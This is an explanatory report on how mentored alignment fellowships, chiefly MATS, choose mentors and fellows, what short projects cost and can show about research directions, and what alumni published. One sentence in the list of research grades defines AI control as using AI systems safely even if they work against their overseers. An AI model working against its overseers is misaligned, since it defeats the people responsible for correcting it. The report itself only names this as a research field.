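# Mentored alignment fellowships such as MATS as tests of new research directions

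## What mentored alignment fellowships are and what testing a research direction requires

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems on data instead of writing rules for their behavior, so a system can do well in testing and still pursue something nobody wanted.

A mentored alignment fellowship is a fixed-term program, usually paid, in which newcomers, called fellows, do alignment research under established researchers, called mentors. The fellows in one run of a program form a cohort. Most of these programs exist to train people. MATS, the best known, describes itself as an educational nonprofit working on the talent shortage in AI alignment and security.

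As well as training people, a fellowship puts a person, a budget and a few months behind a particular idea, sometimes one that hardly anyone has tried. Fellowships can therefore be used as exploratory probes, which are small, time-limited projects meant to show whether a research direction deserves more investment. A research direction is a question or framework that could occupy several researchers for years. A program could be very good at training people but poor at testing research directions, or the reverse.

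### How a fellowship runs

As usual, applicants to MATS's Autumn 2026 cohort, which ran in Berkeley and London from September 28 to December 4, first chose broad tracks, such as Empirical, Theory, or Policy and Governance. Those who advanced then applied to streams within the tracks. Each stream consists of a mentor or mentor team, their research topic, and their fellows. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page compares this second stage to applying to PhD supervisors. When several streams want the same person, MATS makes a single offer based on both sides' rankings, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Places are scarce across the field. Pivotal, a London program, typically accepts around 3% of applicants.

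The next step is choosing a project, and practice varies a great deal even within one program. In a MATS stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and fellows choose the tactics. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, even to pursue ideas the mentor has never considered, but keeps a veto. In a stream MATS listed for Summer 2026 on agent foundations (mathematical and philosophical work on when people can justifiably trust AI systems), mentor and fellow aim to settle on a topic by the second week. The stream run by Anthropic researchers opens with a session where mentors pitch projects and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before they submit preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. Some ideas are probably dropped during that week, and few people outside the stream would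 hear of them.

Research takes up most of the remaining time. MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and overcome obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end.

After that, some fellows continue in an extension, which at MATS means 6 to 12 more months of funded work. Applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply, and Pivotal accepted about 90% in a recent cohort, so few projects end because an extension was refused. Others may end because fellows lose faith in the idea and don't apply, and the acceptance rates don't count those.

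In 2022, when the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran MATS as SERI MATS, the program planned four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor, and, if the sprint went well, eight weeks of research in Berkeley. The sprint was meant to test the fit between participant and mentor, not the merit of the mentor's agenda, which two weeks would have been very little time to judge.

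### Current programs

Six other programs have roughly the same structure. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* brings fellows to a Berkeley research center that hosts many AI safety organizations. Anthropic's fellowship has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot of its own in April. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time. Pivotal is in person in London, and AI Safety Camp forms online teams around project leads. Stipends change quickly. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, and a later posting for its Institute Fellows lists $4,615.

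| Program | Length | Funding | Who proposes projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks; extension of 6–12 months | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for compute, housing, meals and travel | Depends on the stream: mentors assign or offer projects, and some accept fellows' ideas |
| Constellation's Astra Fellowship | 5 months | $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for compute for empirical fellows | Mostly host organizations |
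| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Weekly stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for compute | Anthropic mentors; fellows choose and help shape the project |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | Monthly stipend and compute; no amounts in the announcement | OpenAI names priority areas; fellows work with its mentors |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | Projects can apply for up to $30,000 in research expenses | Mentors |
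| Pivotal | 9 weeks; extension of up to 6 months | £6,000 or £8,000, plus travel, weekday meals, compute and up to £2,000 for housing | Applicants apply to mentors, who guide the scoping |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 3 months, online | No stipend funds when applications opened | Project leads |

In most of these programs, the research idea comes from an established researcher. Pivotal (2025) adopted a "mentor-first approach" so that experienced researchers would guide project scoping from the start. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* explains that host organizations pitch projects to fellows in the technical half of Astra. SPAR lets senior researchers propose anything within its focus areas, but it asks junior graduate students and former MATS fellows who want to mentor to stay close to their existing research.

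A fellowship project generally tests a mentor's idea, so a direction that interests no mentor will rarely be tested. There are exceptions. AI Safety Camp accepts project leads who have finished one earlier safety program or one year of a PhD. Constellation offers an "independent" route in Astra's strategy and governance stream, without a mentor, to people with several years of full-time work in AI safety who want to take on a neglected problem. Neither route guarantees novelty, and AI Safety Camp tells project leads that they don't need an original idea.

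### What counts as a new direction

Nearly every fellowship project produces something new in the sense that nobody had written that exact paper. That is too weak a standard for judging whether fellowships test untried directions, and it helps to grade projects by how much existed when they began:

- A new direction opens a question or framework that few or no researchers were pursuing, and that could keep several of them busy for years. AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their overseers, was once such a direction. Constellation credits Redwood Research, a nonprofit, with establishing it as an agenda and then spreading it through talks, conferences and advice to AI developers.
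- A new method or result inside an existing direction makes progress on a question that other people already share. When Anthropic fellows released open-source tools for tracing the steps a language model takes internally, they added to interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, which already had many researchers.
- A replication or extension repeats earlier work, or carries it to another model, dataset or setting. Running a known interpretability technique on one more safety problem and comparing it with a simple baseline would usually belong here.

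The grades do not rank projects by value. A careful replication that fails can do more to close down a direction than a clever new method does to advance it. Each project should get the grade a well-informed researcher would have given it when it started. A surprising result inside an old direction sometimes starts a new one, and in hindsight people can easily credit the first paper with a plan its authors never had.

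### Four questions for any case

Knowing that a fellow wrote a well-cited paper on an unusual topic settles very little about whether the fellowship tested a direction. Four further facts are necessary:

1. Who supplied the idea?
2. Was anyone already pursuing it?
3. What did the fellowship add?
4. What decision to continue or stop followed?

The origin of the idea matters because a mentor who brings a well-developed agenda has often done the riskiest thinking beforehand. The fellow's labor may still be valuable, but the program has not found a new idea. If the fellow brings the idea, or the program recruits someone from another discipline because of their idea, the program has done some of the searching for new ideas. Co-authored papers rarely make clear who contributed what, so the best evidence tends to be project descriptions written before the work began or accounts from the people involved.

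Earlier work on a question matters for a similar reason. If three groups are already studying it, a fellow's project might speed up progress, but those groups would probably have learned whether the question was promising anyway.

A fellowship's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. This is usually the hardest thing to determine, and it is harder to document than the money, compute and mentor's attention that fellows received. For example, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, fellows in Astra's first cohort, told Constellation that they first started working with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through the program. This is good evidence that Astra introduced them to him, but weaker evidence that their work would not otherwise have existed, since people with shared interests in a small field often meet in other ways.

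A decision has to follow, because a test that changes nobody's plans has little practical value. The decision may be to continue the work through an extension, a new grant, a job on a team that pursues the idea, or a new organization. It may equally be to stop and announce that the idea did not work. Good evidence would tie the decision to what the project found, since a fellow who takes a job at a laboratory and changes topic may have done so because the idea was poor or only because they needed a salary.

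### The price of a probe

The case for using fellowships this way rests largely on their low cost. On MATS's Autumn 2026 terms, ten weeks costs roughly $11,500 in stipend and $18,400 in compute, or about $30,000 per fellow.

This figure leaves out housing, meals, travel, office space and staff. It also leaves out the mentor's time, which may well be the scarcest input, since time spent on an unlikely idea is taken from a likelier one. The figure is too high for fellows who don't use their whole compute budget. It is also per fellow, so the amount per idea doubles if two fellows work on one project and falls if one fellow tries several.

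The extension costs more than the main program. MATS pays each extension fellow $7,680 a month and provides another $8,000 a month for compute, so a six-month extension costs about $94,000 before overheads. Funding a direction through both the main program and a six-month extension therefore costs about $124,000.

Costs are also rising. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS has lengthened the program to 12 weeks, raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and allowed fellows in technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for compute. A technical fellow who spends all of it will cost about $63,000, twice the autumn figure. Five months at Astra with the full compute budget costs $117,000, and four months at Anthropic costs about $127,000 at mid-2026 rates. AI Safety Camp is much cheaper. In a fundraising appeal for its eleventh edition, it put the cost of organizing 25 projects at $40,000, or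 $1,600 each, with participants working unpaid.

Still, $30,000 is modest compared with the cost of employing a researcher. MATS also runs a residency for people with their own long-term agendas, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists its pay at $155,000 to $285,000 a year.

### How much a short project can teach

A low price is only attractive if the result carries information. The following numbers are invented, purely to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that 10% of untried directions are promising. Suppose also that a short project succeeds in 60% of the promising directions and in 20% of the others, because a capable fellow can often get a decent result out of a poor idea. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

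- Chance that a direction is promising after a success: (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.
- Chance that it is promising after a failure: (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%.

If ten of a hundred directions were promising, probing each of the hundred with one fellow would cost about $3 million at the autumn price. Twenty-four projects would succeed, six of them in promising directions. A funder who followed up only the successes would therefore miss four of the ten promising directions, and three-quarters of the directions they did follow up would be poor. On these assumptions, a single probe is a reasonable basis for funding a second, longer one, but not for building a large team or abandoning an idea.

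Real fellowships probably give a weaker signal than this, partly because some fellows are inexperienced. MATS does not require a background in AI safety, and Anthropic does not ask for earlier work in machine learning. Suppose a third of fellows would fail with any idea because they are still learning how to run experiments. The success rates drop to 40% and about 13%. A success still raises the chance to 25%, since the ratio between the two rates has not changed, but a failure now lowers it only to about 7%, because the fellow's inexperience may have caused it.

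The short term also penalizes directions that need long preparation. A new theoretical framework might require months of definitions before anyone can run an experiment or prove a theorem. SPAR requires projects that fit into three months, and AI Safety Camp advises very ambitious project leads to pick a smaller sub-goal. That is sensible management, but completing the sub-goal may be only weak evidence about the larger idea. If promising directions succeeded 30% of the time in so short a period and others 20%, a success would raise the chance that a direction is promising from 10% to about 14%, and a failure would lower it to about 9%, so neither result should change many plans.

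Unpublished failures can also severely distort the evidence. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship. The rest presumably include recent fellows who are still writing and others whose projects did not work out, but an outsider cannot tell which are which. Under the original invented rates, if five fellows independently try the same direction and only the one who succeeds publishes, a reader who knows only of that paper would put the chance that the direction is promising at 25%. Someone who knew all five outcomes would put it at about 2%, because a poor direction would typically produce one success in five. Mentors and program staff, who see the midpoint plans and closing talks, may know about most of the failures, but funders and researchers elsewhere mostly have to rely on the papers.

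## How MATS chooses its mentors and fellows

MATS settles much of what a cohort can test before any fellow arrives, because it picks mentors first and mentors usually bring the ideas. It calls its system a "chain of trust": staff choose advisors, advisors assess prospective mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so at each step they defer to someone who knows more, while keeping some oversight. An untried research direction needs a supporter at every step, and unpopular ideas are much more likely to be rejected at some steps than at others.

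### Mentor selection before the advisors

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that when he first took charge of choosing mentors, in 2022, he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him or who worked around the same office. That cohort had 30 participants. When MATS got funding for 60, he began to worry that his method was an arbitrary way to steer a young field.

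By Winter 2023–24, MATS's executives were judging prospective mentors on six considerations, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' retrospective on that cohort. Five were the research agenda's likely effect on catastrophic risk, the opinions of trusted experts, the mentor's experience, how the mentor would otherwise spend the time, and the effect on the wider field. The sixth was "exploration value", which included whether an agenda could start a paradigm shift if the field turned out to need one. Testing research directions was therefore one of several explicit aims.

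Interpretability featured in 52% of the cohort's closing talks. About 37% of the talks covered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Rocket and colleagues estimate that the whole field has about 500 technical researchers, so a program with around 60 fellows could accidentally shift the field's composition by backing too many mentors of one kind.

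MATS planned to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability in its next program and increase the share of evaluations, control and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. It also planned to add governance mentors and set up an advisory board. Researchers were already working in all of these areas, so the change spread MATS's support more evenly across known directions but did less for directions that nobody had named yet.

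### The Winter 2024–25 selection

MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors for Winter 2024–25. Together they asked for about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. Applicants described their field, their research and mentoring experience, and the projects they might supervise.

MATS staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom twelve were available. The twelve worked at safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most covered several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability and only one on agent foundations.

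Most advisors focused on applicants whose research they knew well. They could rate each applicant from 1 to 10, suggest a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, state their confidence and declare any conflict of interest. The median applicant received four reviews, and all but one received at least three.

Staff then looked mainly at the average rating, taking confidence and conflicts into account. Their rule of thumb was to accept everyone who averaged 7 or higher. They also accepted some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because they suspected that their sample of advisors was biased. They paid special attention to specialists' ratings in certain neglected areas.

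MATS made some decisions outside the rule. It accepted one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field. Several mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so staff gave places to other mentors and drew on the waiting list, again partly for diversity. The final cohort had 77 fellows.

MATS published the numbers by track:

| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
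|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

"AI agency" covered agent foundations, cooperative AI (how AI systems interact with each other), value learning and related theory.

These results fit the plan to reduce interpretability, which was the largest track among applicants, at 28%, but made up only 18% of accepted mentors. It's hard to say whether advisors or staff caused the drop. As many advisors worked on interpretability as on control, yet control applicants were accepted at twice the rate. Interpretability advisors may have rated applicants in their own field harshly, or staff may have used their discretion to favor other tracks. Ratings by track would settle this, but MATS published only the totals.

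The cut to interpretability was also smaller than it looks from the mentor numbers. Interpretability mentors received an average of 2.6 fellows each, against 1.3 in governance, so 23% of fellows still worked on interpretability. AI agency did reasonably well for a group of mostly theoretical topics. MATS accepted its mentors at close to the overall rate of 44%, though only 13% of fellows worked with them.

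The median fellow in this cohort shared a mentor with two others, compared with one other in Summer 2024. For a cohort of fixed size, larger streams mean more work on each agenda but fewer agendas tried.

### How averages treat divisive ideas

Under the Winter 2024–25 rule, a hypothetical proposal with four review scores of 7 would get in automatically. One with scores of 10, 10, 4 and 3, an average of 6.75, would get in only if staff used their discretion to accept it, even though two experts thought it was about as good as a proposal can be.

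This seems backwards for a short, inexpensive test. The program loses little if a project fails, and a success may open a whole new direction, so the high ratings are more informative than the low ones. But most ideas that good researchers dislike are probably bad, and the two 10s might come from people who share the applicant's blind spots.

The band between 5 and 7 can rescue the divisive proposal in two ways. Staff can simply notice the split and decide that the idea would add diversity. They can also lean on the specialists. If the two advisors who gave 10 are the only ones who know the area, and staff count their ratings double, the average rises to 47/6, or about 7.8. (The double weight is invented too; MATS describes "special attention" and gives no formula.)

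An idea with only one supporter fares worse. Ratings of 10, 4, 3 and 2 average 4.75, which is below the band. To reach an average of 5, the ratings from the three unconvinced advisors would have to total 10. Many new directions probably have just one well-placed supporter when they start. The panel had only one specialist in agent foundations, so giving special attention to specialists in that field would have meant trusting one person's opinion.

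MATS has since given its staff more discretion. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor for a later summer program and that 30 advisors reviewed them. Staff accepted roughly the top 10%, rejected roughly the bottom 40%, and made their own choices among the rest. Kidd said that about 80% of applicants were rejected overall. By those rough figures, MATS accepted about 55 applicants, about half of them from the middle group.

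Within that group, MATS chose returning mentors based on ratings from fellows and staff. For new mentors, staff listed the agendas they thought deserved a boost, added people working on those, and filled the remaining places on merit. This should help an unusual agenda that staff already find interesting, but it can't help one they have never heard of. It also couldn't help the roughly 110 applicants who had been eliminated before staff consulted the list.

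### Anonymous advisors

MATS at first kept its advisors' names private and published only totals by field and type of employer. A commenter on its post objected that readers could learn almost nothing from these totals, because knowing that some advisors had worked at an AI company or cared about AI control would not let anyone judge whether the advisors were any good. The commenter wanted names, which would also make particular people accountable.

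MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be honest without fear of reprisals and editors are responsible for the integrity of the process. The commenter responded that anonymous review is fairly recent in the history of science and does not have a great track record. They suggested letting advisors opt in to being named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had done.

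MATS later did roughly that. It named ten of the twelve advisors, including Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Marius Hobbhahn, Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey; the other two asked to stay anonymous. It also named five people who joined the panel for Summer 2025, including Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton. Nanda, Sharkey, Oesterheld and Clifton had all been mentors in Winter 2023–24.

The names address part of the objection, because readers can now see that the panel consisted largely of prominent people with agendas of their own, some of whom had mentored for MATS. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. But an advisor can favor a whole approach without having a conflict of interest involving any particular applicant. Outsiders would need the ratings to check for that, and MATS has good reason to keep them private if it wants advisors to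 be frank.

### The influence of funders

Funders also affect the choice of mentors, although little is public about how. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that the number of fellows MATS could support depended on its funding, which depended somewhat on funders' enthusiasm for that cohort's mentors. Choosing a mentor whom funders disliked could therefore mean fewer fellows.

Kidd told Haimes that from early on he tried to work out how Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, made its decisions, and to reproduce and improve on its process. To do this, he assembled a selection committee of the kind of experts the grantmaker would consult. He said Coefficient Giving liked the system and increased its funding for MATS over time.

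Haimes suggested that this amounted to choosing mentors to suit the funder, but Kidd disagreed. Kidd accepted that in the early days MATS talked more with grant managers about which research they wanted to support. But he said that for at least two and a half years MATS had made its choices without consulting Coefficient Giving, almost as if it were handing out grants on the funder's behalf. He thought some other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, were more selective about the research they wanted MATS to support because they were trying to fill gaps Coefficient Giving had left.

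Kidd's account of MATS as independent is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in presenting it that way, and a funder can have influence without giving instructions. If MATS and its largest funder rely on similar experts, both are likely to reject a direction those experts dislike. A place at MATS is then weaker evidence than it seems that a second group independently found the idea promising. Funders who look for gaps may partly offset this, since they have a reason to pay for mentors the main funder would pass over.

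### Central selection of fellows

Mentors used to run their own searches for fellows. In Winter 2023–24, one stream asked applicants for their favorite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines random, continuous and sudden changes. Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability research, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. This was laborious, but it let mentors with unusual agendas look for people with rare knowledge. In 2025 MATS was still telling most applicants that the mentor they chose would review their application independently.

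Summer 2026 was the first cohort with fully central review, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS application data dated May 10, 2026. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened the applications, then used written rubrics to score those that passed. In the Empirical track, these scores were combined into one, and about 600 top scorers advanced to apply to particular streams. The streams ranked their applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers.

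*Stream–applicant matching*, a page of the analysis, gives a higher count of people who reached the mentors, with 1,059 applicants at the final stage across all tracks. The difference seems to come from the other tracks and from people who entered the Empirical pool by side routes.

For the Empirical track, the formula was:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

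Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics made up only 7% of the composite. MATS multiplied the research skills score by a relevance factor before using it in the formula: 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they were applying to, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. *Are the composite weights right?* records that MATS chose the weights by judgment rather than by fitting them to data.

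The multiplier is expensive for outsiders. The composite runs from 0 to 4, so suppose that each component does as well, and take an invented applicant who scores 3 on all three:

- With directly relevant research, the composite is 1.50 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 3.00.
- With adjacent research, it is 1.275 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 2.775.
- With distant research, it is 0.90 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 2.40.

The applicant from a distant field loses 0.60 points without being any worse at research. Even with perfect scores for technical execution and soft skills, this applicant would total only 0.90 + 1.40 + 0.60 = 2.90, less than someone from the right field who scored 3 throughout.

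Losses of that size could easily matter. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides Empirical applicants into fifths by composite score. Nearly everyone in the top fifth reached the mentors, compared with 58% of the next fifth and 31% of the middle one. Of the top fifth, 29% received a ranking from at least one stream, compared with 8% of the next fifth and 3% of the middle one.

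There is a sensible case for the multiplier, since the program lasts only ten or twelve weeks and someone who already knows the methods can start sooner. Relevance also depends on the stream, so a physicist applying to a stream that uses physics might lose nothing. The multiplier causes the most difficulty for a direction so new that hardly anyone has directly relevant experience. Its best applicants may all have their scores lowered, then compete for places in the next stage against people from crowded fields whose scores weren't lowered.

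Mentors' choices suggest that the formula gave mathematics too little weight. Weights fitted to predict which applicants the streams would rank put mathematics at 23% instead of 7%, and machine-learning engineering at zero instead of 17.5%. The exact figures are unreliable, because the streams had ranked only 65 of the 480 applicants used in the fit, and the fitted weights predicted rankings only slightly better than the original ones.

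The preferences also varied by field. In *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics was the strongest predictor of success with interpretability streams but had a slight negative association with success in dangerous-capability evaluations. Control and oversight streams favored software engineering and soft skills. Any single formula for all streams is therefore a compromise, and it least suits those whose needs differ most from the average.

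Among Empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the composite modestly predicted which ones the streams ranked. An applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher composite than an applicant ranked by none in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This figure measures agreement with mentors, so it can't show whether the applicants MATS turned away would have done good research.

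*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* tracks applicants whom MATS advanced even though they missed the cut-off. MATS advanced 14 because of their results on a coding test, and streams ranked five of them. It advanced others because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. Excluding those recommended only for Nanda's stream, streams ranked 13 of the remaining 118 (11%), compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants at that stage.

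Nanda runs his own selection process. Fourteen of his trainees had failed the central review, but eight of them still received a ranking from at least one stream. Nanda had watched his trainees work, which gave him much better information than a written application would. Interpretability is hardly a neglected field, but the case suggests that a mentor who can run a separate search will find people the composite would exclude. A mentor with a small, unfamiliar agenda may need such a search more but have less time to run it.

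MATS changed its selection process again for the cohort starting in January 2027. Empirical applicants took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before choosing streams. In the other tracks, applicants who passed the first stage went straight to choosing streams. Mentors could then add interviews and work tests before the final matching.

Matching also affects which directions fellows work on. In Summer 2026, 61% of the 108 people who accepted offers joined one of their top three streams, including 37% who joined their first choice. The other 39% joined a stream they had ranked lower or not ranked at all. Some fellows therefore work on an agenda mainly because its mentor wanted them.

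### Who chooses the project

In the final step, a fellow and one mentor usually choose the project together. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that seeks mathematical explanations of neural networks' behavior, they discuss the options and decide based on the center's research goals. One stream in *Strategy and Forecasting* expects fellows to arrive with a starting point they believe in and to follow their own research taste. The mentors must still approve the project, and they may change its scope if it drifts outside their area.

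A divisive idea has a better chance when a mentor chooses fellows than when the panel chooses mentors. A fellow with a strange proposal needs to persuade only one mentor, even if three other experts would have given it a 3. But the proposal must fit the interests of a mentor the panel has accepted, and the fellow must pass a selection process that rewards relevant experience. MATS can therefore test some ideas that its advisors would have rejected, if they are close enough to an agenda the advisors liked.

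In Rocket and colleagues' survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. That gives them a reason to prefer fellows who advance their existing agenda. Still, some mentors use fellows to pursue ideas they would otherwise leave alone. One reported that a project on benchmarks for interpretability would not have happened without MATS, and another was glad to make progress on ideas they had lacked time for.

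### Extensions: people or directions?

MATS first decides whether to keep paying for work it has already seen when fellows apply for an extension. In spring 2024, it required a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan, and independent funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker. It accepted 36 of 50 applicants.

Those rules took some account of the research direction as well as the person. Graders of the Winter 2023–24 research plans gave up to 20 points for the risk a project addressed, 40 for the argument that the work would reduce that risk, and 40 for the planned activities, so 60 of the 100 points concerned why the research was worth doing. The funding requirement also meant an outside grantmaker had to agree to back the work.

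By January 2026 the extension was fully funded, and MATS accepted fellows into it based on a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their milestones (MATS, 2026). The milestones were typically a research plan and a poster, and about 75% of fellows continued. For Autumn 2026, MATS invited applications from fellows who had shown "strong research potential", a criterion about the person rather than the research direction.

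MATS seems to grant extensions based mainly on the fellow's ability, using the project as evidence. The blind review helps keep attention on the work, but a well-executed study of a poor idea can still show that its author is a capable researcher. The endorsing mentor often proposed the idea and may want it to continue. Mentors also rate fellows generously. In Winter 2023–24, they gave an average of 8.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they believed that each fellow should receive further support.

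This makes sense for a program that trains researchers, since a good fellow should not lose support because a risky idea failed. But an extension is weak evidence about the idea unless one also knows whether the fellow kept the same project. Most fellows in the spring 2024 extension wanted more time because they had only just built up momentum in the main program and were far from publishable results. Many of them tested their ideas during the extension, so the decision to grant it came before there was much to judge.

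### The tracks added in Autumn 2026

In Autumn 2026, MATS added a Biosecurity track and a Founding and Field-Building track, bringing the total to seven. The Biosecurity track includes detecting pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing biological AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its mentors come from a different discipline and bring questions that an alignment researcher might never propose. Biosecurity researchers already work on many of those questions, so they would often be new only to MATS.

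In the founding track, the idea can come from the fellow rather than the mentor. Fellows build an organization, program or product, and *Founding and Field-Building* argues that AI safety has more promising ideas than people able to lead them. Halcyon, an investor that mentors in the track, gives fellows full freedom on product and organization-building projects and expects only rough ideas at the start. A mentor from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, sets aside the first week or two for deciding what to do. Other positions offer less freedom. Halcyon's generalist fellows, for example, work mainly on matching job candidates with companies.

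A fellow could use this freedom to start a group around a neglected research direction. But ten weeks of founding work would mostly test whether the fellow can recruit people and raise money, and a group can do both before anyone knows whether its research idea is sound.

*Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 streams under Empirical for Winter 2027 and six under Theory, four of which also appear under Empirical. A fellow who wants to do only theory during the program therefore has very few mentors to choose from.

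## What MATS fellows have published, where they work and what they founded

MATS publishes its results mostly in calls for applications, as short lists of totals. In August 2026, MATS counted 631 alumni, more than 215 publications and more than 17,000 citations. It reported that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, that 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups, and that alumni had started over 30 initiatives. The totals have grown quickly:

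| Source and date | Alumni | Papers | Citations | Share in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2025 | 450+ | 115+ preprints | 5,200+ | 80% of those who finished before 2025 |
| MATS, December 2025 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | About 80% |
| MATS, January 2026 | 500+ | 160+ | 7,800+ | About 80% |
| MATS, spring 2026 | 527 | 200+ | 12,300+ | 80% of those who finished before 2025 |
| MATS, August 2026 | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 75% of those who finished before 2026 |

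Papers less than doubled over this period, while citations more than tripled. Papers take time to collect citations, so most of the new citations probably went to papers fellows had already written. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because MATS counted preprints in 2025 and publications later.

The drop from 80% to 75% is hard to interpret because MATS used a different group for each figure. People who finished in 2025 may still have been looking for work, or some earlier alumni may have left the field. A breakdown by year would distinguish between these explanations.

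The 10% figure is also loosely defined. In a fundraising appeal, Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, described it as the share of alumni who had founded AI safety organizations or teams, so it would include someone who started a team inside an existing company rather than a startup.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS conducted its most detailed published alumni survey to date, covering its first four programs (Winter 2021–22 to Summer 2023). It received 72 responses, a rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

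Many alumni didn't respond to the survey, so the share working on alignment is uncertain. Of the programs' approximately 157 alumni, some 56 reported working on alignment. The true share was 36% if no nonrespondents worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true figure was probably below 78%.

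Few respondents reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. One reported this in time to be counted in the statistics. MATS later listed three people doing such work, two of them in pretraining at Anthropic.

About 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common form of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, so the 68% figure shouldn't be compared with later counts of papers.

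MATS also asked whether the program had made a difference to these publications, and 78% (presumably of those who had published) answered that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the result much harder to use, since someone who thinks a paper would very likely have existed anyway can still choose "possibly". 10% said that MATS sped up publication by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said that it made the work much better.

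A few respondents described what happened to their ideas. One had returned to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another was continuing MATS research in the first year of graduate school at Oxford. A test of a research direction needs this kind of follow-up, but in their short answers neither respondent identified the idea or explained why it seemed worth continuing.

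MATS can also lead people away from unusual research directions. It quotes Thomas Larsen, a former fellow now at the AI Futures Project, as saying that without the program he would have studied infra-Bayesianism on his own because he liked mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about a world too complex for it to model fully. Larsen credits MATS with showing him which parts of the alignment problem mattered most. That was probably good for his career, but it meant one fewer person studying infra-Bayesianism.

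### Publications by cohort

In May 2026, MATS compiled a better record of papers, based on a tracker instead of a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the number of fellows in each cohort with at least one publication, under labels such as "6.0" and "6.1". MATS called the four-month extension after Winter 2023–24 "MATS 5.1", so ".1" marks an extension. The tracker counts each fellow once, under their latest phase, so the 6.0 row holds people who left after the main program and the 6.1 row holds those who continued.

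| Cohort | Left after main program | Continued into extension | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 (5) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| Summer 2024 (6) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| Winter 2024–25 (7) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| Summer 2025 (8) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| Winter 2025–26 (9) | No split yet | No split yet | 12 of 87 (14%) |

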